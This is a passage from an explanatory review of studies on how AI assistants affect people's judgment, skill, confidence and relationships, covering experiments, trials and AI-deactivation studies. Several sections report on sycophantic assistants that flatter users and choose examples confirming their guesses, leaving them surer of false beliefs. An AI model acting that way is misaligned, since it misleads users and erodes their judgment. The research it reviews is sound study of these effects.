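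Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined step, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and keeps control of the rest. The pattern persisted under time pressure. Paying people for each right answer and telling them how they had done seems to have weakened it but didn't remove it. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems) surrendered more.

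"Surrender" may be too strong a word for this evidence. The behavioural sign of surrender is that people do well when the AI does well and badly when it does badly, but the same would be true of anyone who takes advice from a source they reasonably believe is better than they are. A patient whose recovery depends on whether her doctor is right hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. To distinguish surrender from reasonable trust, we'd need to know how accurate participants thought the chatbot was and whether they could easily check its accuracy.

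### What planted errors can tell us

These experiments planted errors in the assistant's answers because, if an assistant is always right, a person who checks every answer and one who checks none will hand in the same work. People missed many of the errors, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed any. This could matter even with a very good assistant, because it will still make some errors.

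The experiments say much less about how often this goes wrong in practice. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough calculation. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. Then:

change in accuracy from access to AI = 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 percentage points

Access to the chatbot helps on balance once it is right more than 37.5% of the time, and adds 21 points when it is right 90% of the time. This assumes people would treat a mostly reliable chatbot as they treated this erratic one, which they might not. Even so, the behaviour that looks alarming when the chatbot gives planted errors would leave most users of a good assistant with more right answers.

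The large overconfidence in the film experiments also depends on the choice of questions. Someone who is 76% sure of advice that is right 10% of the time is overconfident by 66 percentage points. If the advice were right 76% of the time, the same person, equally sure, would not be overconfident. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the hardest question but were frequently correct on the others. They chose the weaker model to isolate the reaction to bad advice, and they state that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

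They also argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Most of them had presumably used chatbots that answer trivia well, and a person can delegate sensibly to a tool that then fails. The displaced right answers and the effect of money are better evidence of carelessness, since both suggest that people had knowledge they could have used.

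Six questions without feedback also cannot show how trust develops. The students described earlier grew more resistant to an assistant that was always wrong once they saw the correct answers, but users are less likely to develop that resistance to an assistant that is wrong on one question in fifty.

Nobody planted ChatGPT's errors on the law-school problems, where it was wrong about a third of the time. Its users were only about three points less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The gap was hardly larger for people working alone, at between four and five points. So AI users do trust wrong answers that arise naturally, though people working alone on hard logic problems also trust their own wrong answers.

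### When the assistant agrees with its user

An assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what she already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled how this would affect a perfectly rational user and then tested it on real people. Their model resembles the simulation of delusional spirals described earlier, but it doesn't assume that the assistant invents evidence.

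The user has several hypotheses *h* about how something works. On seeing an example *d*, she updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in *h* ∝ (probability of *d* if *h* is true) × (old belief in *h*)

An unbiased assistant draws its examples from the world, and a user who sees enough of them settles on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. A sycophantic assistant first asks for the user's hypothesis and then draws its examples from that. The user doesn't know this and treats the examples as independent evidence.

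Suppose a user is playing a game in which she has to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance to "any three even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose also that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. She names the narrow rule, and the assistant offers 8-10-12. That sequence had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so her belief in the narrow rule rises from 60% to 94%. She is now nearly certain of a false rule, even though every step of her reasoning is valid.

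Among many such users, 60% would name the narrow rule and 40% the broad one. Most of those who name the broad rule see a sequence that refutes the narrow one, but about a tenth see a sequence that fits both and become 94% sure of the narrow rule. Afterwards, 64% of all users are 94% sure of the narrow rule and 36% have ruled it out, so the average belief in it is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general. Each user becomes surer, but the population learns nothing from the conversation. With an unbiased assistant, nine in ten of these users would have ruled out the narrow rule after one example.

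The proof assumes that users name each hypothesis with a probability equal to their degree of belief in it. If everyone instead named the hypothesis they thought most likely, the average would also move towards the false rule.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct. They then received a new sequence from the chatbot and did the same, for three rounds. The researchers varied how the chatbot behaved.

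| Chatbot's behaviour | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| Sequences chosen to break the user's rule | 14.1% |
| Instructed to praise the user, free to choose sequences | 11.8% |
| Sequences chosen to fit the user's rule | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a comparable amount. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, which is a clear difference. The difference between confirming and refuting sequences was small enough to be due to chance, although that comparison is the closest to the theory.

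Choosing examples that fit the user's guess probably did more damage than praise, because participants succeeded more often with the chatbot instructed to make them feel clever than with the one given no such instruction. The confidence results are less reliable than the discovery rates because 16% of those who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. No group played without a chatbot, and participants couldn't propose their own sequences. Someone with a real problem can usually look for evidence elsewhere, although people working alone also tend to test examples that fit their guess.

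Flattery may matter more for beliefs about oneself. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues, and by Cheng and colleagues, on sycophantic AI. In the work by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and participants rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants in both cases rated the sycophantic assistant favourably, so users may go back to it. These are among the few single-session results in which talking to an AI changed people's general view of themselves. That makes them more relevant to drift than scores on film trivia, although they don't establish that the change lasted.

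An assistant can also pass its own bias on to users, and this can build up within a session. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The answers leaned slightly towards sad, and an AI trained on them leaned further the same way. New participants who worked with that AI over repeated rounds became more biased, and more so than people who worked with other humans. Accurate AI improved people's judgments. For an accountant, this suggests that many small exposures to a consistent error could shift judgment more than one large exposure to a random one, though a session of repeated rounds is much shorter than a year of use.

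### What remains when the assistant is gone

AI use can cause drift only if some effect is present when the person works alone. Liu and colleagues found such an effect after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Their three experiments involved 1,222 people in total. In the first, the former AI users solved 57% of the final fraction problems alone, while the comparison group solved 74%. The former AI users also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the other group, although skipping gained them nothing.

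That gap is too large, for a reason Liu and colleagues point out. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with a chatbot could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. They therefore kept 185 of 191 AI users but only 120 of 163 others, so the comparison group had lost more of its weakest members. In the larger second experiment described earlier, they screened everyone with a short test before practice. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer reliable. Even with this better design, AI users did modestly worse once they had no help. The evidence that they give up more easily is weaker, and in that experiment it came mainly from people who said they had mostly asked for answers.

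*Designing Against Deskilling* describes a later experiment with 704 people in the UK, modelled on Liu and colleagues' fraction task. People who had practised with an AI solved 62% of the final problems alone, compared with 65% for people who had practised without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the 6 points in the earlier study. The assistant gave complete answers only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of the people who had it without added feedback or rewards ever asked. Most of these participants therefore handed over little of the work, which would limit any harm if handing over work is what weakens people.

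After practice, participants also predicted how many of the six final problems they would solve without help, which is the measure that matters most for drift. Errors in these predictions didn't differ reliably between people who had practised with AI and people who hadn't, and every group underestimated itself. Their confidence in individual answers also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Participants had two advantages in assessing themselves that the accountant rarely has. They saw the correct solution after every practice problem, and they knew in advance that the test would be unaided.

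Fernandes and colleagues' first study had a similar result. Before starting, participants estimated that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After about forty minutes with ChatGPT, the estimate was 11.61. Their estimate of what ChatGPT could solve alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7, well above its real average. The session seems to have raised their opinion of the AI without changing their opinion of themselves. Participants weren't tested without ChatGPT, but if they resembled the earlier sample that averaged 9.45, they overrated themselves by about two points both before and after the session. This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly start taking credit for an assistant's work, at least when they are asked to rate their own ability and the AI's separately.

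The event-planning result doesn't contradict this. Colombatto and colleagues asked people how confident they had been in planning that one event, which many had done with AI help. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that they thought they had become better planners.

Other findings suggest that people can overrate what they know or can do alone. In the Othello study described earlier, former AI users played no better alone than the comparison group but rated their solo success higher. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Confidence that people pick up from an AI can also last after they stop using it, as it did in the income-prediction experiment.

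The results may differ because of what participants learned about their own ability during each experiment. Those who predicted their scores well had just worked through problems with the solutions visible. Feedback also seems to have kept the borrowed confidence from lasting in the income-prediction experiment. Fluent help without such feedback is more worrying, and probably more common at work.

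*Designing Against Deskilling* cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that comes closest to the worrying case in which people lose skill without noticing. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse on the exam they then took alone, and they didn't recognise that their performance had suffered.

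## Trials with repeated AI use over days and weeks

To measure how much of an effect lasts between sessions, researchers have to test the same people again days later, before they next use the assistant. A test given minutes after a session also picks up effects that may not last. Few trials include both tests, and the best-known trial that does is mostly cited for the less informative of its two results.

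### Four weeks of judging news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions held two weeks apart. Each item was a picture with a headline, and the fakes were AI-generated. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and rated their confidence. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

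The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, could search the web and had instructions to argue for the correct answer. People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. Those who started out wrong changed their minds 81% of the time, while those who started out right nearly always kept their answer.

The researchers also compared people's unassisted accuracy in week 4 with that in week 0, separately for the start and end of the session. The interval in the last column is calculated from their reported test.

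| | Start of session, before AI | End of session, after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last talking to the chatbot | Two weeks (in week 4) | Minutes |
| Change from week 0 to week 4 | −6.8 points | −15.3 points |
| 95% interval | −15.3 to +1.7 | About −24 to −7 |
| The same change in items per person, out of four | About a quarter of an item | About six-tenths of an item |

We can learn about lasting change only from the start-of-session result. When people took that test in week 4, they hadn't spoken to the chatbot for two weeks, so any effect it had on their scores must have lasted that long. They took the other test at the end of a 40-minute session, after up to nine rounds of discussion on each of four items. In terms of the minimal model, the first test measures the drift that remains, and the second also includes the latest push and any other effects of the session.

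The start-of-session result is unclear. The best estimate is a loss of 6.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss more than twice as large. Accuracy at the start of the session was slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that people recovered somewhat between sessions but built no lasting skill, but the evidence for recovery is weaker than it looks. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, and if we treat them as independent, the interval around that difference is roughly −4 to +21. So we can't be confident that people did worse at the end of sessions than the start-of-session trend would predict.

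The end-of-session scores fell, but not necessarily because people relied on AI. Fatigue could also explain the fall, but only if it grew over the weeks, since people were presumably tired at the end of the first session too. That seems plausible, because the novelty had probably worn off by the third round of the same task, and the researchers paid people for finishing, not for accuracy.

Harder items could also explain the drop in scores. All the news came from a pool of 49 items, and if the fakes shown late in the study happened to be better made, scores would have fallen without any change in skill. This fits the results quite well, because better fakes would lower scores only on the fakes. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI for checking became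 less vigilant. But if people had simply become readier to believe what they saw, they should also have got more of the real items right, unless they were already getting nearly all of them.

The trial had no comparison group judging the same items over the same four weeks without a chatbot, which Rani and colleagues list among its limitations. Such a group would have faced the same fakes and the same boredom, so its results would have largely shown whether the chatbot caused the decline. If people without AI had also lost 15 points, the chatbot would not explain the drop. If they had improved with practice, it would have done more harm than the reported figure suggests.

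The sample also shrank from 105 recruits to 67, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares people with themselves, so this loss can't have produced the decline on its own, but those who stayed may have responded to the chatbot differently than the others would have.

Rani and colleagues used written answers from weeks 0 and 4 to class 18 participants as "progressive learners", who started out sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. They treat this feeling as false confidence, but the decline in accuracy is an average over all 67 participants, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. The classification is also loose, since participant 48 appears as an example of both the "growing skeptics" and the "dependency developers". The confidence ratings would be a better guide to overconfidence, but the main analysis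 covers accuracy.

Participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often by week 4 (28.5%, up from 20.9%, by keyword count). The researchers read this as a sign of overreliance. However, they had removed in advance every item that the chatbot misclassified, so agreeing with it more was a sensible response to its excellent record.

### How "15 points worse" became the headline

The paper's abstract reports that unassisted performance fell by 15.3% between week 0 and week 4. It explains that the unassisted test came after the conversations with the AI but leaves out the 6.8-point result.

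MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* then described the fall as 15 percentage points "compared to before the study started". But the 15.3-point fall is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already discussed four items with the chatbot. Measured from before anyone had used it, the change is 6.8 points, and that estimate is uncertain. According to MIT News, the magazine Fast Company reported that people who use AI for fact-checking became 15% worse at spotting fake news without it, which a reader would naturally take to mean a lasting loss of skill.

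MIT News also reports the advice that an assistant should ask guiding questions instead of supplying answers. The evidence for this here is thin, though the advice may well be right. The researchers had a language model sort the conversations into 21 kinds of strategy and looked for correlations with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with better unassisted accuracy afterwards (0.29, barely statistically significant), but with that many comparisons, about one such result would be expected by chance. In the same analysis, asking people how confident they were correlated with worse accuracy afterwards (−0.42). A study would need to assign the strategies at random before either result could justify redesigning an assistant.

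### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

The news trial had only three sessions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more sessions and a much larger sample. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, one that challenged their views, a neutral one, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics were personal dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery should do the most damage there. The group without AI only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

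The clear effects were on relationships. Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with other people. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation.

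The measures closest to judgment barely differed between the sycophantic and neutral assistants. Intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, was practically the same with both, and people were about as certain of their own perspective after each conversation. Users of the sycophantic assistant didn't reliably rate themselves higher relative to the average person. They may have rated themselves slightly higher relative to people they knew, but the evidence was weak and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

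This is evidence against the idea that flattery inflates people's self-image a little more each time. In a single-session study by Rathje and colleagues, people rated themselves as more intelligent after talking to a sycophantic AI. If that effect built up across conversations, it should have been easy to see after 12. The effect may fade between conversations, or it may depend on the topic, since Rathje and colleagues studied political views and Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal dilemmas. In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make users blame the other person in a conflict more. That seems inconsistent with the result from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants became more convinced that they were in the right.

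The null results do not rule out the start of a slow drift in self-assessment. Judging from the reported p-values, any loss of humility was probably smaller than about 0.1 standard deviations, but self-ratings relative to the average person could have risen by as much as 0.17. In the minimal model, if each week of use adds 0.05 and 90% of the accumulated drift carries over to the next week, the drift would be 0.14 after three weeks, small enough for the trial to miss, and would eventually level off near 0.50.

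These comparisons also measure the effect of flattery rather than AI use in general. If talking to any assistant made people surer of themselves, the sycophantic and neutral groups would both shift by the same amount, and the difference between them would be zero.

The change in where people would go for advice appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. Among the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the assistant kept growing, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier chats. The minimal model predicts an effect that appears quickly and then stays level if little of it lasts from week to week but continued use renews it. A lasting change that happened once could equally produce this pattern. Testing people again a month after their last conversation would distinguish between these explanations, but the trial ended when the conversations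 did.

### Exposure, personalisation and heavy use

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an assistant affects people more when it has information about them. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand.

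In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no reliable difference to closeness. After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than people whose chatbots were not personalised. Repeated exposure therefore seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

The researchers randomised personalisation but gave everyone the same number of sessions, so the only evidence for an effect of exposure is that ratings rose during the week. Ratings may have risen because people got used to the interface or to answering the same questions every day. The analysis also covers only people who finished all five sessions, and those who were warming to the chatbot least may have been the most likely to quit.

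Two of the outcomes are closer to judgment. At the end of the week, participants chose from an AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. Their self-efficacy, meaning their general belief that they can cope with problems, didn't differ either. But everyone in the trial had used AI for five days, so we can't tell from these results whether AI use itself changed anything.

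The amount of use raises a similar problem. In a four-week trial that *Tailored to you* cites, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot, and to different kinds of conversation. The assigned versions had no reliable effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse on these measures, whichever version they had. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, the trial can't establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both.

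The three-week trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by asking one group to talk to a companion chatbot and another to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day. Both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but it increased people's desire to connect with others. The increase was about half a point after one week and about the same after two, so the difference wasn't growing.

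The table separates the outcomes that concern judgment from those that concern relationships or trust.

| Trial | AI use | Group without AI | Judgment | Relationships and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 3 sessions in 4 weeks | No | Unassisted accuracy lower at the end of sessions, unclear at the start | Agreement with the chatbot rose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Yes, surveys only | No reliable effect of flattery on humility, certainty or self-rating against the average person | More inclined to ask AI for advice, less satisfied socially |
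| *Tailored to you* | 5 sessions in 5 days | No | No effect of personalisation on accepting impossible ideas or on self-efficacy | Closeness, perceived competence and willingness to take advice rose |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for 4 weeks | No | Not a main outcome | No reliable effect of assigned versions, worse outcomes among heavy users |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Daily for 3 weeks | Yes, word games | Not a main outcome | Desire to connect rose, loneliness unchanged |

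Most of the reliable changes are in the last column, and they could eventually affect judgment. If the accountant stops discussing her awkward cases with a colleague because the assistant is easier to talk to, she loses someone who might have corrected her. But greater trust in an assistant isn't itself a decline in judgment, and it may be deserved.

### Learning trials with an unassisted test

Trials in education more often end by testing what people can do without AI, but they usually measure whether people learn a new skill rather than whether they lose one they already have.

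*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the school trial that found harm students did not notice. The researchers gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chat interface, and others used a tutor with prompts designed to protect learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, states that the practice material made up about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

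During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with the ordinary interface and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. Once the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary interface got grades 17% lower than students who had never had access. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, so a large benefit during practice doesn't have to mean that students learn less.

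The trial compared students who used the ordinary interface with classmates who practised without AI, so the 17% gap may consist entirely of mathematics they failed to learn rather than mathematics they forgot. The accountant learned her trade before the assistant arrived, so her risk is losing skills she already has, which this trial didn't measure.

The trial compared groups that the researchers had assigned. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also compared people by how much AI they chose to use, and its results show how much that choice can matter. The experiment came from the same laboratory as the ordering-puzzle study described earlier. It lasted about an hour, and the analysis included 132 people. In the middle phase, some could take a small penalty to get an AI hint that revealed the position of one of six objects, others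 could do the same for a hint that revealed three positions, and the rest had no AI.

Heavy users, who took hints on more than 40% of the puzzles, did much worse in the final unaided phase than people with similar starting scores who had taken none. The heavy users placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle, compared with 4.99, and took about 37 seconds longer. Light users did about as well as the non-users they were matched with, perhaps slightly better.

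The randomised comparison showed much smaller differences. People with access to the three-object hints did about as well alone afterwards as people who never had AI. Those with the one-object hints did somewhat worse, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical standard. The matching accounted for people's performance in the first phase, but not in the middle phase. Someone who gets stuck halfway through will ask for more hints and will probably also do worse at the end, even if the hints are harmless.

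This experiment has one result on self-assessment. Among people with the three-object hints, those who started out weaker were more inclined to believe they had "found a strategy" than those who started out stronger (4.37 against 4.04), although they solved the final puzzles at half the rate. Among people without AI, weaker and stronger starters gave nearly equal ratings. This is what we'd expect if people were taking credit for the AI's help. But each subgroup had only about 20 people, and believing you have found a strategy isn't the same as believing you are good at the task.

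Researchers need to change how people use an assistant experimentally to find out whether it affects what they learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* did this in its fraction-arithmetic experiment with 704 people. Between practice problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skill, and were prompted to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned ten points for a correct answer reached with little or no help, but one point if they had asked for the complete solution.

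The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about 50%. The points made no detectable difference to either. Because the researchers assigned the feedback at random, this is much better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. It doesn't prove that asking for fewer complete answers helped, because the feedback may also have made people concentrate harder. The study also covered only a single session, and De Jong's warning that users learn to click through prompts to reflect applies here too.

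The most encouraging evidence comes from classrooms. In *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2025) pooled 29 studies and found a moderate positive effect on what they call higher-order thinking. Problem-solving improved most, followed by critical thinking, while the effect on creativity was fairly small. Students who were better at managing their own learning gained more.

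Some of those studies were quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare existing groups, such as school classes, without assigning students at random. A class that gets the new AI tool may also have a more enthusiastic teacher. The tools that Zhao and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work also differ from an ordinary chatbot, and include a chemistry assistant that imitates an expert's guidance and chatbots that students argue with to prepare for debates. The positive average is therefore mainly evidence about AI used as part of a planned lesson.

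### How the results can differ in sign

These findings look contradictory, but a simple calculation can produce both gains and losses from the same assistant. Suppose that people learn something from each problem they work out themselves and something, usually less, from each ready-made answer they read:

learning = (problems worked out × gain from each) + (answers read × gain from each)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accountant spends an afternoon practising a new set of tax rules. She gains 1 unit from each problem she works out and 0.4 from each answer she reads, and with the assistant she gets through 15 problems instead of 10. A trainee with no background gains only 0.2 from each problem she attempts alone, because she mostly gets stuck.

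| Who practises, and how | Worked out alone | Answers read | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, no AI | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Accountant, asks only when stuck | 12 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Accountant, asks for most answers | 5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Trainee, no AI | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Trainee, asks for every answer | 0 | 15 | 6.0 |

The accountant learns more than she would have alone if she asks the assistant only when stuck, and less if she asks it for most of the answers. The average effect across many users could be positive, negative or very close to zero, depending on how many of them behave each way. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites earlier work in which having an assistant made no average difference to learning, but people who asked for explanations understood more and people who asked for solutions understood less.

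The trainee gains from the assistant even though she hands over everything, because her alternative is so poor. The choice of comparison group matters for the same reason. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems improved by 17% and those who received no help improved by less than 2%. Practising without help taught people almost nothing, so there was little learning for the AI to displace. Bastani and colleagues' comparison students were taking ordinary mathematics classes, where practising without AI presumably taught them much more.

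Results also depend on what the final test measures. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a meta-analysis of programming studies that found generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. Scoring the code people wrote with AI would therefore have shown a benefit that an unaided exam would not.

Classroom evidence is mixed on whether the effects of AI use change with duration, although duration might be expected to matter most for drift. Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains in studies lasting 8 to 16 weeks, the opposite of what a steadily accumulating harm would produce. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer studies. Both compare different studies, and a semester-long course differs from a two-week one in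 its teachers, subject and tests as well as its length. To see whether an effect grows, researchers would have to test the same students repeatedly over several months, without AI during the tests.

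## Experiments that take the assistant away

A trial lasting months needs a comparison group that goes without AI, and people willing to do that are getting hard to find. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this when it asked experienced programmers to work without AI on a random half of their tasks. More programmers refused to take part than before, and 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay, but it mainly blames programmers' rising expectations of AI.

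In a deactivation experiment, researchers take AI away from a randomly chosen group of existing users for a set period and compare them with users who keep it. If long use has changed people, some of the change may reverse during the break. Researchers have already studied Facebook and Instagram this way.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. All had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. They gave the comparison group a one-day break to make the study's purpose less obvious and the two groups' dropout rates more similar.

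A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Someone who used another assistant on her phone, such as Gemini, would have gone unnoticed unless she admitted it. Among people who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to the rules. The analysis also includes people who broke the rules, so it estimates the average effect of assigning someone a break (the intention-to-treat effect), which is probably a little smaller than the effect of a complete break.

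Participants filled in short daily questionnaires, five surveys between the start of the study and the end of the break, and a follow-up two weeks later, when everyone could use AI again. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the fourteen-day and one-day groups.

| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 | not measured |
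| In-person contact | +0.18 | not measured |
| Time spent working | no reliable difference | not measured |
| Emotional state | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Feeling competent | no reliable difference | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | no reliable difference | +0.18 |

The effect on loneliness is small. A drop of 0.10 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The effect may not have grown after the break, because the 95% intervals implied by the reported p-values overlap (about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second). Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI, so a break may restore some of the human advice that an assistant displaces.

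Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, as we might expect if the effect builds up slowly. But the researchers couldn't assign account age at random, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. How many minutes people spent with AI each day made no difference, which doesn't fit any simple explanation in which more exposure does more harm.

### Feeling competent and being competent

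The follow-up result on felt competence, a very general kind of self-assessment, is the closest this experiment comes to measuring judgment. Zhao and colleagues asked people how capable they felt but didn't test what they could do, so we don't know whether the fourteen-day group had become more competent or only felt that way.

Suppose the accountant took such a break in December, when she was getting 64 out of 100 questions right without AI and was 76% confident in her answers. If the break raised her unaided score to 70, she would be right to feel more capable. If her score stayed at 64 while her confidence rose to 80%, the break would have made her more overconfident.

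The direction of the result is a little surprising, because if people had been taking credit for the AI's work, losing the AI should have lowered their opinion of themselves. Perhaps they rediscovered skills they had stopped using. But the fourteen-day group also earned an $80 bonus for keeping to the rules, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and pride in completing a difficult challenge for money might make anyone feel capable and in control. However, that pride should have been strongest on the day the break ended, when the groups didn't reliably differ. The fourteen-day group may also have felt more capable at follow-up because they had their assistant back.

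Dropout makes the result less certain. By the follow-up, the researchers had lost 73 of the 306 people in the fourteen-day group (24%) and 110 of the 319 in the one-day group (34%). Suppose people who struggled without AI were likelier to quit, so that the missing members of the fourteen-day group felt 0.3 standard deviations less competent than those who stayed. Suppose also that the missing members of the one-day group felt 0.3 more competent than those who stayed. Then:

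change in the estimate = −(0.24 × 0.3) − (0.34 × 0.3) ≈ −0.17

That would remove almost all of the 0.18 difference. If the missing people differed from the others by 0.3 in the same direction in both groups, the estimate would change by only about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues used a method that assumes dropout depends only on information they had recorded, and nobody can confirm that assumption from the data.

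Taking AI away doesn't always produce this pattern of dropout. In a self-study experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), 20 people without AI and 9 people with it left before the exam. Zhao and colleagues' participants may have stayed through the longer break because they had $80 at stake.

### What a two-week break can detect

The minimal model helps here. If we ignore the comparison group's single day off, people who stop for two weeks miss two weekly pushes of size *d*. By the end, only a share *r* of the earlier push would have survived:

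gap between the groups after two weeks = *d* + *rd* = *d*(1 + *r*)

The drift that people had already built up doesn't appear in this formula because both groups start the experiment with the same amount and lose the same share of it. The table shows what would happen after a year of use if *d* is 0.05 standard deviations.

| *r* | Drift after a year | Two weeks later, still using AI | Two weeks later, without AI | Gap |
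|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.403 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 2.600 | 2.700 | 2.600 | 0.100 |

The gap is nearly the same whether a year of AI use has changed people a little or a lot. In the last row, the people who stopped did not recover at all, and the gap comes entirely from two more weeks of drift in the comparison group. So this design cannot detect a loss that doesn't recover within two weeks. A twelve-week break would distinguish these cases, with gaps of 0.10, 0.36 and 0.60, but few users would agree to one.

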